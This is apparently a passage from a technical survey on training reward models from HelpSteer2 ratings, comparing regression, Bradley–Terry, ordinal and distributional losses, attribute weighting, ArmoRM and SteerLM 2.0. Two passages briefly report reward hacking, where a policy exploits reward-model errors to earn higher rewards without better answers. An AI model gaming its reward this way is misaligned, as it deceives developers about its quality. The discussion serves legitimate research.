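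*Diffusion Reward Models* uses a more flexible method. A small network starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a set of scores, and repeating this many times produces a distribution. The predicted helpfulness scores fell into separate groups for 63% of responses that had both low and high human ratings, but also for 38% of responses whose ratings were within a point of each other, so a split prediction is only weak evidence that the human ratings were split. The distributions were still useful for deciding which comparisons to skip. On one test of helpfulness, skipping the 30% of comparisons with the most uncertain predictions raised accuracy from 80.8% to 88.1%.

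Absolute ratings have an advantage over comparisons here, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, proved. In their model, people's opinions of a response follow a normal curve with mean $r$ and standard deviation $s$. The probability that someone prefers the first of two responses is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right)$$

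where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves this probability unchanged. Comparisons therefore cannot reveal how widely opinions vary in absolute terms, just as they cannot reveal a prompt offset. When people compare responses only within a prompt, each prompt can have its own unknown scale as well as its own offset.

Two coarse absolute labels per response are enough to determine the mean and standard deviation of its ratings. Suppose 84% of people would rate a response above 1 and 16% would rate it above 3. If the ratings follow a normal curve, these thresholds lie one standard deviation below and above the mean, so the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1. For another response with shares of 69% and 31%, the mean would still be 2 but the standard deviation would be 2. A reward model trained only on the mean would treat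 the two responses as identical.

Fang and colleagues tested this with labels from AI models, not people. A small Bradley–Terry model trained on preferences from HelpSteer3 scored 79.4% on RewardBench, and a model with the two extra labels scored up to 83.8%. Some of that gain may come from the knowledge of the stronger models that supplied the labels.

They also compared majority votes with soft labels, which record the share of annotators who preferred each response. On HelpSteer3, soft labels scored 79.4%, against 77.7% for majority votes. On MultiPref, a dataset with four annotators per pair, majority votes scored higher, at 75.9% against 71.7%. But in reinforcement learning with the MultiPref reward models, the policy trained against the majority-vote model soon deteriorated as it exploited the reward model's errors.

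*Judging the Judges* (2026) applies filtering to AI judges. Two models score each response during reinforcement learning. If their scores differ by more than a set threshold, the response receives the average reward of the other responses to that prompt, so it has no direct effect on the update. HelpSteer2's limit would correspond to a threshold of half the scale.

Three to five ratings also give only a very rough estimate of a population's opinions. If 70% of people prefer one of two responses, three randomly chosen annotators will all agree 37% of the time, and most of them will pick the less popular response 22% of the time. Reliably predicting the spread of opinion would take more annotators per response than HelpSteer2 had, or a model that can learn how opinions vary from many similar responses.

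## How a reward model is trained by regression on ratings

Each HelpSteer2 response has five target numbers, one for each attribute, calculated by combining the annotators' scores. Regression training adjusts a language model to predict these numbers from the text.

### From a language model to five scores

A regression reward model has the same structure as a Bradley–Terry reward model, except that its output layer can produce several numbers. Wang and colleagues used a linear layer, which computes each attribute score as a weighted sum:

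$$\hat{s} = W\,h(x,y)$$

Here $h(x,y)$ is the list of numbers that represents the end of the response in the language model's final layer, $W$ is a table of weights with one row per attribute, and $\hat{s}$ is the list of five predicted scores. In Llama 3 70B, $h$ contains 8,192 numbers, so the new layer adds only about 41,000 weights to a model with 70 billion.

Training minimizes the mean squared error between the predictions and the labels $s_k$:

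$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\big(\hat{s}_k - s_k\big)^2$$

The better summary in the blue-light example has labels of 4, 4, 4, 3 and 2. If the model predicts 3.5, 3.8, 3.9, 2.6 and 2.4, the squared errors add up to 0.62 and the loss is about 0.12.

The main HelpSteer2 settings were:

- Two passes over the training data (two epochs), in batches of 128 responses. With about 20,300 training responses, this comes to only about 320 updates.
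- A constant and very low learning rate, $2\times10^{-6}$ for Llama 3 70B and $7\times10^{-7}$ for the larger Nemotron-4 340B. The team tried five rates for each model. Low rates limit how much a short training run can disturb what the language model already knows.
- Selection by validation loss. The team kept the saved versions with the lowest error on the 5% of the data that it had held back.

Developers also choose how many attributes the model predicts. HelpSteer2-Preference (Wang et al.) reports that a model trained on helpfulness alone scored 93.0 on RewardBench, while one trained on all five attributes scored 92.4. This small difference gives no sign that the extra attributes improve the ranking of responses.

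The choice of starting model can affect how well a reward model performs. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 40 chat models with up to 10.3 billion parameters, using both regression and Bradley–Terry training. The best models beat the Llama 3 model of similar size by 3% to 14%. Earlier fine-tuning also helped. A reward model built on the plain Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.9 on RewardBench, while one built on a version fine-tuned on example answers scored 84.2.

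### How the two losses act on a pair of responses

At each step, training moves a score in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount that depends on the slope. For a single attribute, the squared error moves the predicted score $\hat{s}$ in proportion to

$$2\,(s - \hat{s})$$

The gradient of the regression loss is zero when the prediction equals the rating, and it changes sign when the prediction overshoots. The Bradley–Terry loss raises the preferred response's score and lowers the other's, each in proportion to $1 - \sigma(d)$, where $d$ is the preferred response's score minus the other's. This amount shrinks as $d$ grows but never reaches zero.

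The table applies both formulas to two pairs of responses, one rated 3 and 3 and the other rated 4 and 1. A positive number means training raises the score. The Bradley–Terry numbers for the tied pair are for an annotator who slightly preferred the first response.

| Ratings | Current scores | Squared error | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 3.4 and 2.7 | −0.8 and +0.6 | +0.33 and −0.33 |
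| 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 | 0 and 0 | +0.5 and −0.5 |
| 4 and 1 | 3 and 2 | +2 and −2 | +0.27 and −0.27 |
| 4 and 1 | 4 and 1 | 0 and 0 | +0.05 and −0.05 |
| 4 and 1 | 5 and 0 | −2 and +2 | +0.007 and −0.007 |

For the tied pair, squared error brings both scores to 3, while the Bradley–Terry loss separates them. For the pair rated 4 and 1, both losses first widen the gap between the scores. Squared error stops widening the gap at 3 and narrows it if it goes past 3, but the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

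Conflicting preferences can give the Bradley–Terry loss a minimum at a finite reward gap. If 70% of annotators prefer the first response and training includes all their votes, the loss is lowest when the gap $d$ satisfies $\sigma(d) = 0.7$, which is at about 0.85. But most preference datasets, including HelpSteer2-Preference after its filtering, give each pair a single winner, so a large model can memorize the pairs and keep widening their gaps.

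### What regression gains

Regression can learn from tied pairs. In HelpSteer2, about 27% of pairs have equal helpfulness ratings. Converting the ratings into preferences would discard these pairs, but regression treats a pair rated 3 and 3 as two ordinary examples of mostly helpful responses. But this also trains the model to give both responses the same score, even though annotators consistently preferred one response in nearly half of these pairs.

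Regression may also tolerate more passes over the data. Following NVIDIA's methods, Ahrabian and colleagues used two passes for regression and one for Bradley–Terry training, but they did not choose these numbers by experiment. A second pass might work for regression because, as the table shows, a rating that the model already predicts well causes little further change. Wang and colleagues made seven passes with direct preference optimization, whose loss has the same logistic form as Bradley–Terry's. They trained on preferences converted from HelpSteer2's ratings, at a tenth of the reward model's learning rate. Regression models can also memorize annotators' errors, which is one reason to select a version by validation loss.

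Regression keeps scores near the rated range. Wang and colleagues report that regression models usually give scores between 0 and 4, while the scores of their best Bradley–Terry model on RewardBench ran from −33.50 to 2.654. That model started from a regression model trained on the 0–4 scale, so its scores drifted out of the range during later training steps. One of those steps extrapolated the model's weights beyond their trained values, which may account for part of the drift.

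### What regression loses

Squared error depends on exact values, even when a developer needs only the right order. Suppose raters give two responses scores of 4 and 3. One model predicts 3.4 and 3.5, for a total squared error of 0.61. Another predicts 2.8 and 1.9, for a total of 2.65. Training favors the first model, although only the second ranks the responses correctly.

The exact values are also noisy. *Poolwise* (2026) reports a single-rater reliability of 0.62 for HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings, measured by comparing one annotator with the others. If 0.62 is roughly the correlation between two annotators, the average of three ratings has a reliability of about 0.83. The remaining 17% of the variance would be noise, so even a perfect model would typically miss the labels by about half a point.

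Squared error also pulls uncertain predictions towards the mean. Suppose a response relies on a cited study, and the model can't determine whether the study exists. If annotators give half of such responses a 4 and the other half a 0, the model minimizes its expected squared error by predicting 2, even though no annotator would give that score.

A reward model's predictions can vary much less than the ratings it was trained on. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a baseline model that explains about 36% of the variance in HelpSteer's helpfulness ratings. If a model predicts the mean rating for each response and explains this share of the variance, the standard deviation of its predictions is only $\sqrt{0.36} = 0.6$ times that of the ratings. If its average prediction also rises linearly with the actual rating, responses rated 4 would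 receive about 3.2 on average, and responses rated 0 about 1.8.

Shrinking every prediction by the same proportion does not change how responses rank, but the ranking can go wrong when the model is more certain about some responses than others. If it predicts HelpSteer2's average of 2.87 for an unfamiliar response, that response outranks one it correctly rates 2. Bradley–Terry scores also move closer together when the model is unsure, but the loss does not pull them towards a dataset average.

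### Ratings as ordered categories

Squared error treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, but the rubric only establishes that a 4 is better than a 3. On HelpSteer2's correctness scale, a drop from 4 to 3 allows small omissions, while a drop from 3 to 2 allows false statements, and a user might consider the second drop much larger.

The spacing between rating levels can change which response scores higher. Suppose annotators give one response a 3 every time and another a 4 half the time and a 2 the other half. Both average 3, but the second scores higher if a 4 is really worth 5 points, and the first scores higher if a 3 is worth 3.5. HelpSteer2's labels have this problem before training starts, because averaging three annotators' scores already assumes equal steps.

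Ordinal regression estimates the spacing from the data. The model produces one quality score $f$ for a response and learns a rising series of thresholds $t_0 < t_1 < t_2 < t_3$, which separate the five levels. In the most common version, the probability of a rating no higher than level $k$ is

$$P(s \le k \mid x,y) = \sigma\big(t_k - f(x,y)\big)$$

Subtracting neighboring cumulative probabilities gives the probability of each level, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the annotator's rating. With thresholds of −2, −1, 0.5 and 3 and a quality score of 1, the probabilities of ratings from 0 to 4 are about 5%, 7%, 26%, 50% and 12%. A rating of 3 covers a wide range of quality because the last two thresholds are far apart.

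This loss behaves like squared error for middle ratings and like the Bradley–Terry loss for extreme ones. For a response rated 3, the loss is lowest at a score of 1.75, halfway between the two thresholds around that rating. For a response rated 4, the loss is $-\log\sigma(f - t_3)$, which is the Bradley–Terry loss with the top threshold in place of the rejected response's score. This loss keeps falling as the score rises, so the score has no upper limit.

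Recent work has mostly applied ordinal models to comparisons. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) learns the thresholds together with the reward, but from preference strengths, and *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) learns a distribution over ordered levels from preferences. Neither tests whether ordinal regression beats squared error on ratings of single responses. The closest test is Zhang and colleagues' five-way classifier, which was slightly less accurate than ordinary regression. However, the classifier ignores the order of the levels as well as their spacing.

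### Predicting a range of ratings

Other methods predict a distribution of ratings instead of only the average. The simplest adds a spread to an existing prediction. SteerLM 2.0, an updated version of SteerLM, required a probability for each rating level, so Wang and colleagues rescaled the predicted score to a value $r$ between 0 and 1 and used a Beta distribution with parameters $24r$ and $24(1-r)$. A predicted helpfulness of 3 then has a standard deviation of about 0.35 points. Every response with the same predicted score gets the same spread, so the method cannot distinguish responses that raters agree on from those that receive a mix of high and low ratings.

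Quantile regression learns the spread from data. A quantile is the value below which a given share of ratings falls, so the 0.9 quantile lies above 90% of them. To estimate the quantile at level $\tau$, the model minimizes the pinball loss

$$\rho_\tau(s-q) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(s-q) & \text{if } s \ge q \\ (1-\tau)\,(q-s) & \text{if } s < q \end{cases}$$

where $q$ is the predicted quantile and $s$ is the rating. For $\tau = 0.9$ and a prediction of 3, a rating of 4 costs 0.9 and a rating of 2 costs 0.1. Predicting too low costs nine times as much as predicting too high, so the prediction settles where 90% of ratings are lower.

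Using quantiles partly addresses the objection about spacing. For ratings of 1, 3 and 4, the median is 3 and the mean is 2.67. If the top level were scored as 10 instead of 4, the median would still be 3, but the mean would rise to 4.67. The advantage disappears if a developer averages the quantiles to get a single reward.

*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) predicts 19 quantiles, from 0.05 to 0.95, for each of 19 attributes drawn from eight datasets, including HelpSteer. Dorka left the language model unchanged, computed its representation of each response once, and fitted a separate linear model for each quantile. This takes little compute, but separately fitted quantiles can cross. For example, the predicted 0.6 quantile can fall below the predicted 0.5 quantile.

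Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, used HelpSteer2 and assumed that ratings follow a normal curve. For each attribute, their model predicts a mean $\mu$ and a variance $v$. One version minimizes the negative log-likelihood, which is, apart from a constant,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log v + \frac{(s-\mu)^2}{2v}$$

A large variance reduces the penalty for a wrong mean but increases the first term of the loss, so predicting a large variance lowers the loss only where the model's errors tend to be large.

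The other version draws a random score from the curve and computes its squared error. On average, this loss equals $(\mu - s)^2 + v$, so reducing the variance $v$ always lowers it. Lou and colleagues found that the predicted spread shrank to around 0.01. This version is therefore close to ordinary regression with noise added during training.

A normal curve has only one peak, so it cannot represent the ratings of a response that half of annotators love and half hate. *Diffusion Reward Models*, by Wang and colleagues (a different team from NVIDIA's), introduces a diffusion model that does not have this limit.

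If each response has only one label, a wide prediction from any of these models may mean that people would disagree about the response, or that the model can't tell it apart from better and worse ones. Dorka suggests training on the conflicting individual ratings as a next step.

### Measured gains

The table compares each method with a model that predicts one number per attribute. The diffusion score averages six results from five benchmarks, including RewardBench 2.

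| Method | Test | Distributional model | Single-number model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 quantiles | RewardBench | 91.2 | 90.8 |
| Normal curve, likelihood loss | RewardBench | 87.6 | 88.3 |
| Normal curve, sampled loss | RewardBench | 89.9 | 88.3 |
| Diffusion | Average of six results | 66.2 | 62.3 |

The single-number model in the first and last rows is ArmoRM, which predicts the same 19 attributes and started from the same 8-billion-parameter reward model. Dorka's model scores 0.4 points higher, which would be about 12 of RewardBench's 2,985 prompts if all prompts counted equally.

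Lou and colleagues got their best result, 89.9, with the loss that removes the spread. The likelihood version, which does model a distribution, scored slightly below plain regression. The 89.9 came from merging two models trained with different random seeds, while the likelihood version was a single model. Merging improved plain regression only marginally, so merging may not explain the whole gain.

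The diffusion model has the largest advantage, 3.9 points, but more than half of it comes from one benchmark, RMB, where it scored 78.0 against ArmoRM's 64.6. The average gain across the other five results is about 2 points. On RewardBench 2, it scored slightly lower than ArmoRM, at 65.6 against 66.5, and it scored only 56.5 with one sample per response instead of 32, so it needs repeated sampling.

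Wang and colleagues also compared the diffusion model's predictions with the unfiltered HelpSteer2 ratings. For helpfulness, the predicted and actual distributions were 0.80 points apart on average, compared with 1.03 when the overall distribution of ratings was used as the prediction for every response. For correctness, the model was closer than this baseline on the same measure but slightly further away on two others.

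Distributional models are more useful when a developer can use the uncertainty estimates. Pan and colleagues trained a quantile model on HelpSteer, then adjusted the width of its ranges until they contained 90% of held-out ratings. Its mean squared error was 0.39 on the half of the test responses it was most certain about, compared with 0.61 for the baseline on a random half. The best of the other uncertainty methods reached 0.40, so most of the benefit came from setting aside uncertain predictions rather than from using the quantile model to identify them.

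The uncertainty can also affect reinforcement learning. Lou and colleagues lowered the reward for responses with uncertain scores, then had GPT-4 compare the trained policies with the starting model. The policy trained without this penalty won 60.2% of comparisons, and the policy trained with it won more. Dorka instead used a reward that gives extra weight to the lowest quantiles. The resulting policy had higher low-end scores than one trained on the average, and a similar average score. The same reward model supplied both the training signal and these scores, so the experiment does not show whether people would see fewer bad responses.

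## How attribute scores become a single reward, and what an absolute scale allows

A regression reward model trained on HelpSteer2 returns five attribute scores for each response. Best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning need a single score, so developers have to decide how much weight to give each attribute.

### Weighting the attributes

Wang and colleagues combined three of HelpSteer2's attributes into what they call a goodness score:

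$$\text{goodness} = 0.65 \times \text{helpfulness} + 0.8 \times \text{correctness} + 0.45 \times \text{coherence}$$

A response with top marks on all three attributes gets a reward of 7.6. The team used this formula when training language models. When they tested the 70-billion-parameter reward model on RewardBench, they also added 0.55 × complexity and subtracted 0.4 × verbosity.

The choice of weights can decide which response wins. Suppose the reward model gives two responses these scores:

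| | Longer response | Shorter response |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 4 | 3 |
| Correctness | 3 | 3 |
| Coherence | 4 | 4 |
| Complexity | 2 | 2 |
| Verbosity | 4 | 1 |
| Reward with the goodness formula | 6.80 | 6.15 |
| Reward with the RewardBench weights | 6.30 | 6.85 |

Under the goodness formula, the longer response scores 0.65 higher because it is one point more helpful. The RewardBench weights also subtract 1.2 for its three extra points of verbosity, so the shorter response scores 0.55 higher.

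An attribute's influence on the reward also depends on how much its scores vary. Multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of the human ratings gives 1.02 for correctness, 0.83 for helpfulness and only 0.29 for coherence, because most responses score near the top of the coherence scale. Helpfulness and correctness nearly always rise together, so how a developer divides the weight between them makes little difference.

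### Why tuning on the test benchmark is a problem

Wang and colleagues chose the weights that best separated the better responses from the worse ones on RewardBench, the same benchmark they used to report the model's accuracy. They used RewardBench again to choose the weights for the five-attribute model in HelpSteer2-Preference, trying values from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. This gives $21^5$ (about 4.1 million) combinations, although many rank responses identically because only the ratios between the weights matter.

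A benchmark score should estimate how well a model will do on comparisons its developers have not seen. Five weights are too few to fit 2,985 prompts individually, so the search probably inflates the score only slightly through luck. The more serious risk is that the weights fit patterns specific to the benchmark. If its better responses tend to be short, a negative weight on verbosity will raise the score whether or not users want short answers. The positive weight on complexity may have a similar origin, since technical language is not a merit under the rating rubric. Wang and colleagues also trained language models with weights chosen on RewardBench, so any such patterns could affect those models too.

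Developers can avoid this by fitting the weights to a separate set of human preferences. *REMOR* (2025) describes a system that trains a language model to write peer reviews, with a reward that covers several aspects of a review. One of its reward formulas takes its weights from a model of the form

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\,\big(s_k(y_1) - s_k(y_2)\big)\Big)$$

where $s_k$ is the score for aspect $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit gave some aspects negative weights, which made no sense for qualities that a good review should have, so the team required positive weights and treated ties as a third outcome. The preferences in HelpSteer2-Preference could serve the same purpose for HelpSteer2's attributes and leave RewardBench for the final test. In that case, a negative weight on verbosity would be reasonable.

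### Helpfulness alone against all five attributes

A developer can avoid weights altogether by training the reward model on helpfulness only. Wang and colleagues tried both versions with Llama 3.1 70B Instruct:

| RewardBench section | Five attributes | Helpfulness only |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.0 | 97.2 |
| Chat hard | 85.5 | 84.2 |
| Safety | 94.0 | 94.6 |
| Reasoning | 95.1 | 95.8 |
| Average | 92.4 | 93.0 |

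A gap of 0.6 points is too small to show that the extra attributes do harm, but the five-attribute model had an advantage in the comparison because its weights came from a search on the test itself. That search included a weight of 1 for helpfulness and 0 for everything else, so the model's helpfulness score alone can't have done better than 92.4. Learning the other four attributes therefore did not make its helpfulness predictions more accurate than those of the model trained only on helpfulness.

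Four-fifths of the annotators' scores thus produced no measurable gain in overall ranking accuracy, which is consistent with the very high correlation between correctness and helpfulness. The only sign of a benefit is the 1.3-point lead on the chat-hard section. The extra scores can still help a developer see why a response scored badly or request a particular kind of response.

### ArmoRM and weights that depend on the prompt

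Fixed weights treat a mathematics problem and a request for dangerous instructions alike. ArmoRM, a reward model that Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, chooses the weights for each prompt. This team is separate from the one at NVIDIA. It built the model in four steps:

1. The team took a Bradley–Terry reward model based on Llama 3 8B, froze its parameters and fitted a linear layer that predicts 19 kinds of rating from eight datasets.
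2. Most of the 19 scores rose with verbosity, so the team subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each: $r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}$. They chose each $\lambda_i$ so that the adjusted score had no rank correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset.
3. They added a gating network, a small neural network that reads the model's representation of the prompt and returns 19 weights $g_i(x)$. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The reward is $R(x,y) = \sum_i g_i(x)\, r_i'(x,y)$.
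4. They trained only the gating network, using the Bradley–Terry loss on ten preference datasets.

The length correction is necessary because non-negative weights cannot penalize verbosity. But it may remove credit that longer answers deserve, since it treats all correlation with length as bias.

Suppose a model can either refuse a risky request, scoring 1 for helpfulness and 4 for safety, or comply, scoring 4 for helpfulness and 0 for safety. If the gate assigns weights of 0.2 to helpfulness and 0.8 to safety, the refusal gets a reward of 3.4 and compliance gets 0.8. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the refusal gets 1.3 and compliance gets 3.6.

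ArmoRM averaged 90.8 on the four main sections of RewardBench, compared with 84.7 for the Bradley–Terry model it started from and 92.0 for NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer2. Its largest gains over the starting model were on the chat-hard section, from 65.1 to 76.8, and on reasoning, from 86.4 to 97.3. The comparison did not include a version with fixed weights, so it does not separate the gate's contribution from that of the new ratings and preferences.

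Prompt-dependent weights also make the final score harder to interpret. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for examining reward models' internals, warns against describing ArmoRM by a single direction in its internal representation, because the effective direction changes with the prompt. Because the weights change, a final score of 3 might mainly reflect safety on one prompt and correctness on another, although the 19 separate scores keep their meanings.

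A later design trains on ratings and preferences together. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attaches two output layers to one language model. One layer learns a single score from preferences with the Bradley–Terry loss, and the other learns attribute scores from ratings by regression. Training minimizes the sum of the two losses, so both kinds of label update the shared model.

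They tested the design for reward hacking, in which a policy earns higher rewards without giving better answers. The prompts came from a different source than the reward model's training data, and a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model was used in place of human judgment. Attribute scores helped during reinforcement learning even when they came from a separately trained model. In best-of-N sampling, however, adding those separately trained scores gave worse results than using an ordinary Bradley–Terry model alone, because the attribute predictions were weak. The joint model beat all the alternatives in both reinforcement learning and best-of-N sampling.

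The joint model's preference score worked about as well alone as when averaged with the attribute scores. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a theorem. Under certain conditions, including a positive relationship between preferences and ratings, the average attribute score $r_m$ and the preference score $r_s$ satisfy $r_m \ge c\,r_s - \varepsilon$ for every response. A high preference score therefore guarantees a minimum average attribute score, but this is useful only if $\varepsilon$ is small. A plain average of HelpSteer2's attributes also rises with verbosity, so a high minimum does not ensure a good response.

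### The prompt offset and the range of scores

A Bradley–Terry model's scores have no fixed zero. Take any function $f(x)$ that depends only on the prompt and add it to every score. The predicted preference between two responses to that prompt becomes

$$\sigma\big([r(x,y_1) + f(x)] - [r(x,y_2) + f(x)]\big) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

In pairwise training, adding the same offset to every score leaves the predicted preferences and the training loss unchanged, because the offset cancels when one score is subtracted from another. In regression, adding 2 to a prediction that exactly matches its rating raises the squared error from 0 to 4, so training corrects the offset.

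Because a single network scores every prompt, the offsets are determined by its initial weights and how it generalizes, not drawn at random, but the loss does not constrain them.

The rubric defines each level of a regression model's 0–4 scale, so a 3, for example, means "mostly helpful". NVIDIA's best preference-trained model, whose scores ran from −33.50 to 2.65, has no such levels. A response that scored −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse one in its pair, which Wang and colleagues give as a reason not to interpret such scores in isolation.

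That observation is weaker evidence of prompt offsets than it may seem. If a model's scores for better and worse responses overlap, the two will usually be equally common at some score, and this can happen on a 0–4 scale too. A wide range of scores shows only that the scale is stretched. HelpSteer2's ratings would allow a more direct test, which would check whether the model's average score for each prompt rises with the average human rating of the responses to that prompt.

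### When the offset matters

The effect of an offset depends on how a developer uses the scores:

| Use | Effect of a prompt offset |
|---|---|
| Choosing the best of several responses to one prompt | None |
| Making preference pairs from responses to one prompt | None |
| Reinforcement learning with a separate baseline for each prompt | None |
| Reinforcement learning with one baseline for all prompts | Noisier updates |
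| Keeping every response above a fixed score | Wrong responses kept or dropped |
| Finding the prompts that a language model answers worst | Misleading results |

Filtering by a threshold can fail even when a Bradley–Terry model ranks the responses to each prompt correctly. Suppose the two responses to one prompt deserve ratings of 4 and 3, and the model scores them −12 and −13. The two responses to another prompt deserve 1 and 0, and the model scores them 2 and 1. A developer who keeps every response scored above 0 will keep the two bad responses and drop the two good ones.

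A developer with ten responses to each prompt can use either kind of reward model to keep the highest-scoring one. But many fine-tuning datasets have only one response per prompt, and even the best of ten may be poor. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend regression models for filtering fine-tuning data, though they consider Bradley–Terry models best suited to reinforcement learning.

A fixed threshold on regression scores still needs checking against human ratings. Training with squared error pulls uncertain predictions towards the mean, so a cutoff of 3.5 could reject many excellent responses on subjects where the model predicts ratings poorly.

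In reinforcement learning, an offset does not change the average direction of the updates. The basic update for a response is its reward times the gradient of its log-probability. Averaged over the responses that the policy $\pi$ might write, the offset contributes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[f(x)\,\nabla \log \pi(y\mid x)\big] = f(x)\,\nabla \sum_y \pi(y\mid x) = f(x)\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

With only a few responses per prompt, the offset's contribution is rarely exactly zero. A large positive offset can make a poor response more likely just because the policy sampled it. This effect averages out over many samples, but it slows learning.

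A baseline calculated for each prompt removes this noise. HelpSteer2-Preference used REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, with four responses per prompt. The algorithm compares each response's reward with a baseline, the average reward of the other three. If the rewards are −12, −13, −15 and −16, the first response is 2.67 above its baseline. Adding 14 to all four gives 2, 1, −1 and −2, and the first response is still 2.67 above its baseline.

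The original HelpSteer2 paper used PPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm. It normalized each reward by subtracting the average goodness score of all HelpSteer2 responses and dividing by the standard deviation. This sets one zero point for the whole dataset, so differences between prompts remain. PPO also trains a second model, the critic, to predict rewards. The critic can learn a prompt's offset, but its errors add noise.

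The model initially scored 55.7 on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts with responses graded by an AI judge. With the same preference-trained reward model, REINFORCE raised the score to 85.0 and PPO raised it to 58.6. Wang and colleagues suspect that errors in the critic limited PPO's improvement. REINFORCE also used four times as many responses per training step, so the result does not isolate the effect of the baseline.

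Wang and colleagues argued in the HelpSteer2 paper that Bradley–Terry scores are difficult to train language models against because their offsets differ between prompts. That objection applies when training uses one baseline for all prompts. A per-prompt baseline removes the offset, but it also removes the absolute level of a regression score, so the 0–4 scale offers little advantage in that case.

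### Whether order is enough

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model does not need accurate scores at all, as long as it puts responses in the right order. Any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward, such as its cube, would select the same best response. For any two prompt–response pairs, they require

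$$\big(\hat r(x_1,y_1) - \hat r(x_2,y_2)\big)\big(r(x_1,y_1) - r(x_2,y_2)\big) > 0$$

where $r$ is the true reward and $\hat r$ is the learned one.

This supports the view that developers don't need an absolute scale to choose among responses to one prompt. But the condition also covers responses to different prompts, and a prompt offset can violate it. In the filtering example, the model ordered each pair correctly but scored both bad responses above both good ones. Comparisons within prompts therefore cannot establish the order that Sun and colleagues require.

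Sun and colleagues propose comparing responses to different prompts, partly because these pairs tend to differ more in quality and should be easier to judge. In their model, an annotator picks the better response with probability $\sigma(\beta\,\Delta r)$, where $\Delta r$ is the quality gap and $\beta$ is the annotator's skill. If $\beta = 1$ and the quality of responses to each prompt is normally distributed with variance 1, annotators in this model label about 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly. If average quality also varies between prompts with variance 1, they label about 72.5% of different-prompt pairs correctly.

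The calculation assumes that annotators compare responses to different prompts as reliably as responses to the same one. To decide whether a recipe is better than an explanation of a tax rule, an annotator must judge how well each response meets its own request. That is close to giving two absolute ratings, so differences in how annotators use the scale might affect these comparisons too.

They also propose labeling each response separately as a winner or a loser and training an ordinary classifier, whose output serves as the reward. This sets a zero point for each prompt, but not an absolute one, because every pair contributes one winner and one loser even when both responses are excellent or both are useless.

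Order is also not enough for all kinds of training. With the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is now the weight of the penalty. An offset multiplies every term for a prompt by the same factor and cancels. A transformation that stretches the gaps does not. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model, $\beta$ is 1 and their rewards differ by 1, the best policy writes the better one 2.7 times as often. If the gap grows to 3, the ratio becomes 20, although the order is the same.

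A weighted sum of attributes also depends on the spacing between rating levels, not just their order. Suppose two responses are equally coherent, but the first scores 4 for helpfulness and 2 for correctness, while the second scores 2 for helpfulness and 4 for correctness. Leaving out coherence, the HelpSteer2 formula gives them 4.2 and 4.5. If the top level of helpfulness were worth 5 instead of 4, the first response would have the higher reward, at 4.85.

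### SteerLM 2.0

In a weighted sum of attribute scores, more verbosity always raises the reward or always lowers it, depending on the sign of its weight. SteerLM instead lets the user request a level for each attribute, such as average length for verbosity, so each score in its training data needs to mean the same thing on every prompt.

The original method does not check that the trained model's responses have the requested scores. Wang and colleagues developed SteerLM 2.0 to use the reward model for this purpose. It works as follows:

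1. The team converts the reward model's scores into $P(a\mid x,y)$, the probability that response $y$ has the requested attribute levels $a$.
2. Bayes' rule gives the ideal model to imitate: $P(y\mid a,x) \propto P(a\mid x,y)\,P(y\mid x)$. Here $P(y\mid x)$ comes from an ordinary fine-tuned language model, so an ideal response is both natural and likely to have the requested levels.
3. The original SteerLM model writes ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts.
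4. For each response, the team calculates a target share $w_i'$, based on the ideal model, and a current share $b_i'$, based on the model in training. Each set of shares adds up to 1 over the ten responses.
5. Training changes each response's log-probability in proportion to $w_i' - b_i'$. At the start, every current share is 0.1, so a response with a target share of 0.25 becomes more likely and one with a target share of 0.02 becomes less likely.
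6. The improved model writes new responses for a second round.

Wang and colleagues requested a 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence and a 2 for complexity and verbosity. The earlier HelpSteer work had requested a 4 for all five attributes, but HelpSteer2's responses are longer and more complex, and middle levels of complexity and verbosity worked better.

The table compares the results with those of the same base model trained on the same conversations without attribute labels. In MT Bench, GPT-4 Turbo grades answers to 80 two-turn questions on a scale from 1 to 10. TruthfulQA tests whether a model picks true answers over common misconceptions. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often an AI judge prefers a model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's, correcting for length.

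| Model | MT Bench | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attribute labels | 7.96 | 0.603 | 32.9 | 39.6 |
| SteerLM | 8.17 | 0.592 | 31.1 | 39.3 |
| SteerLM 2.0, first round | 8.24 | 0.591 | 31.1 | 38.8 |
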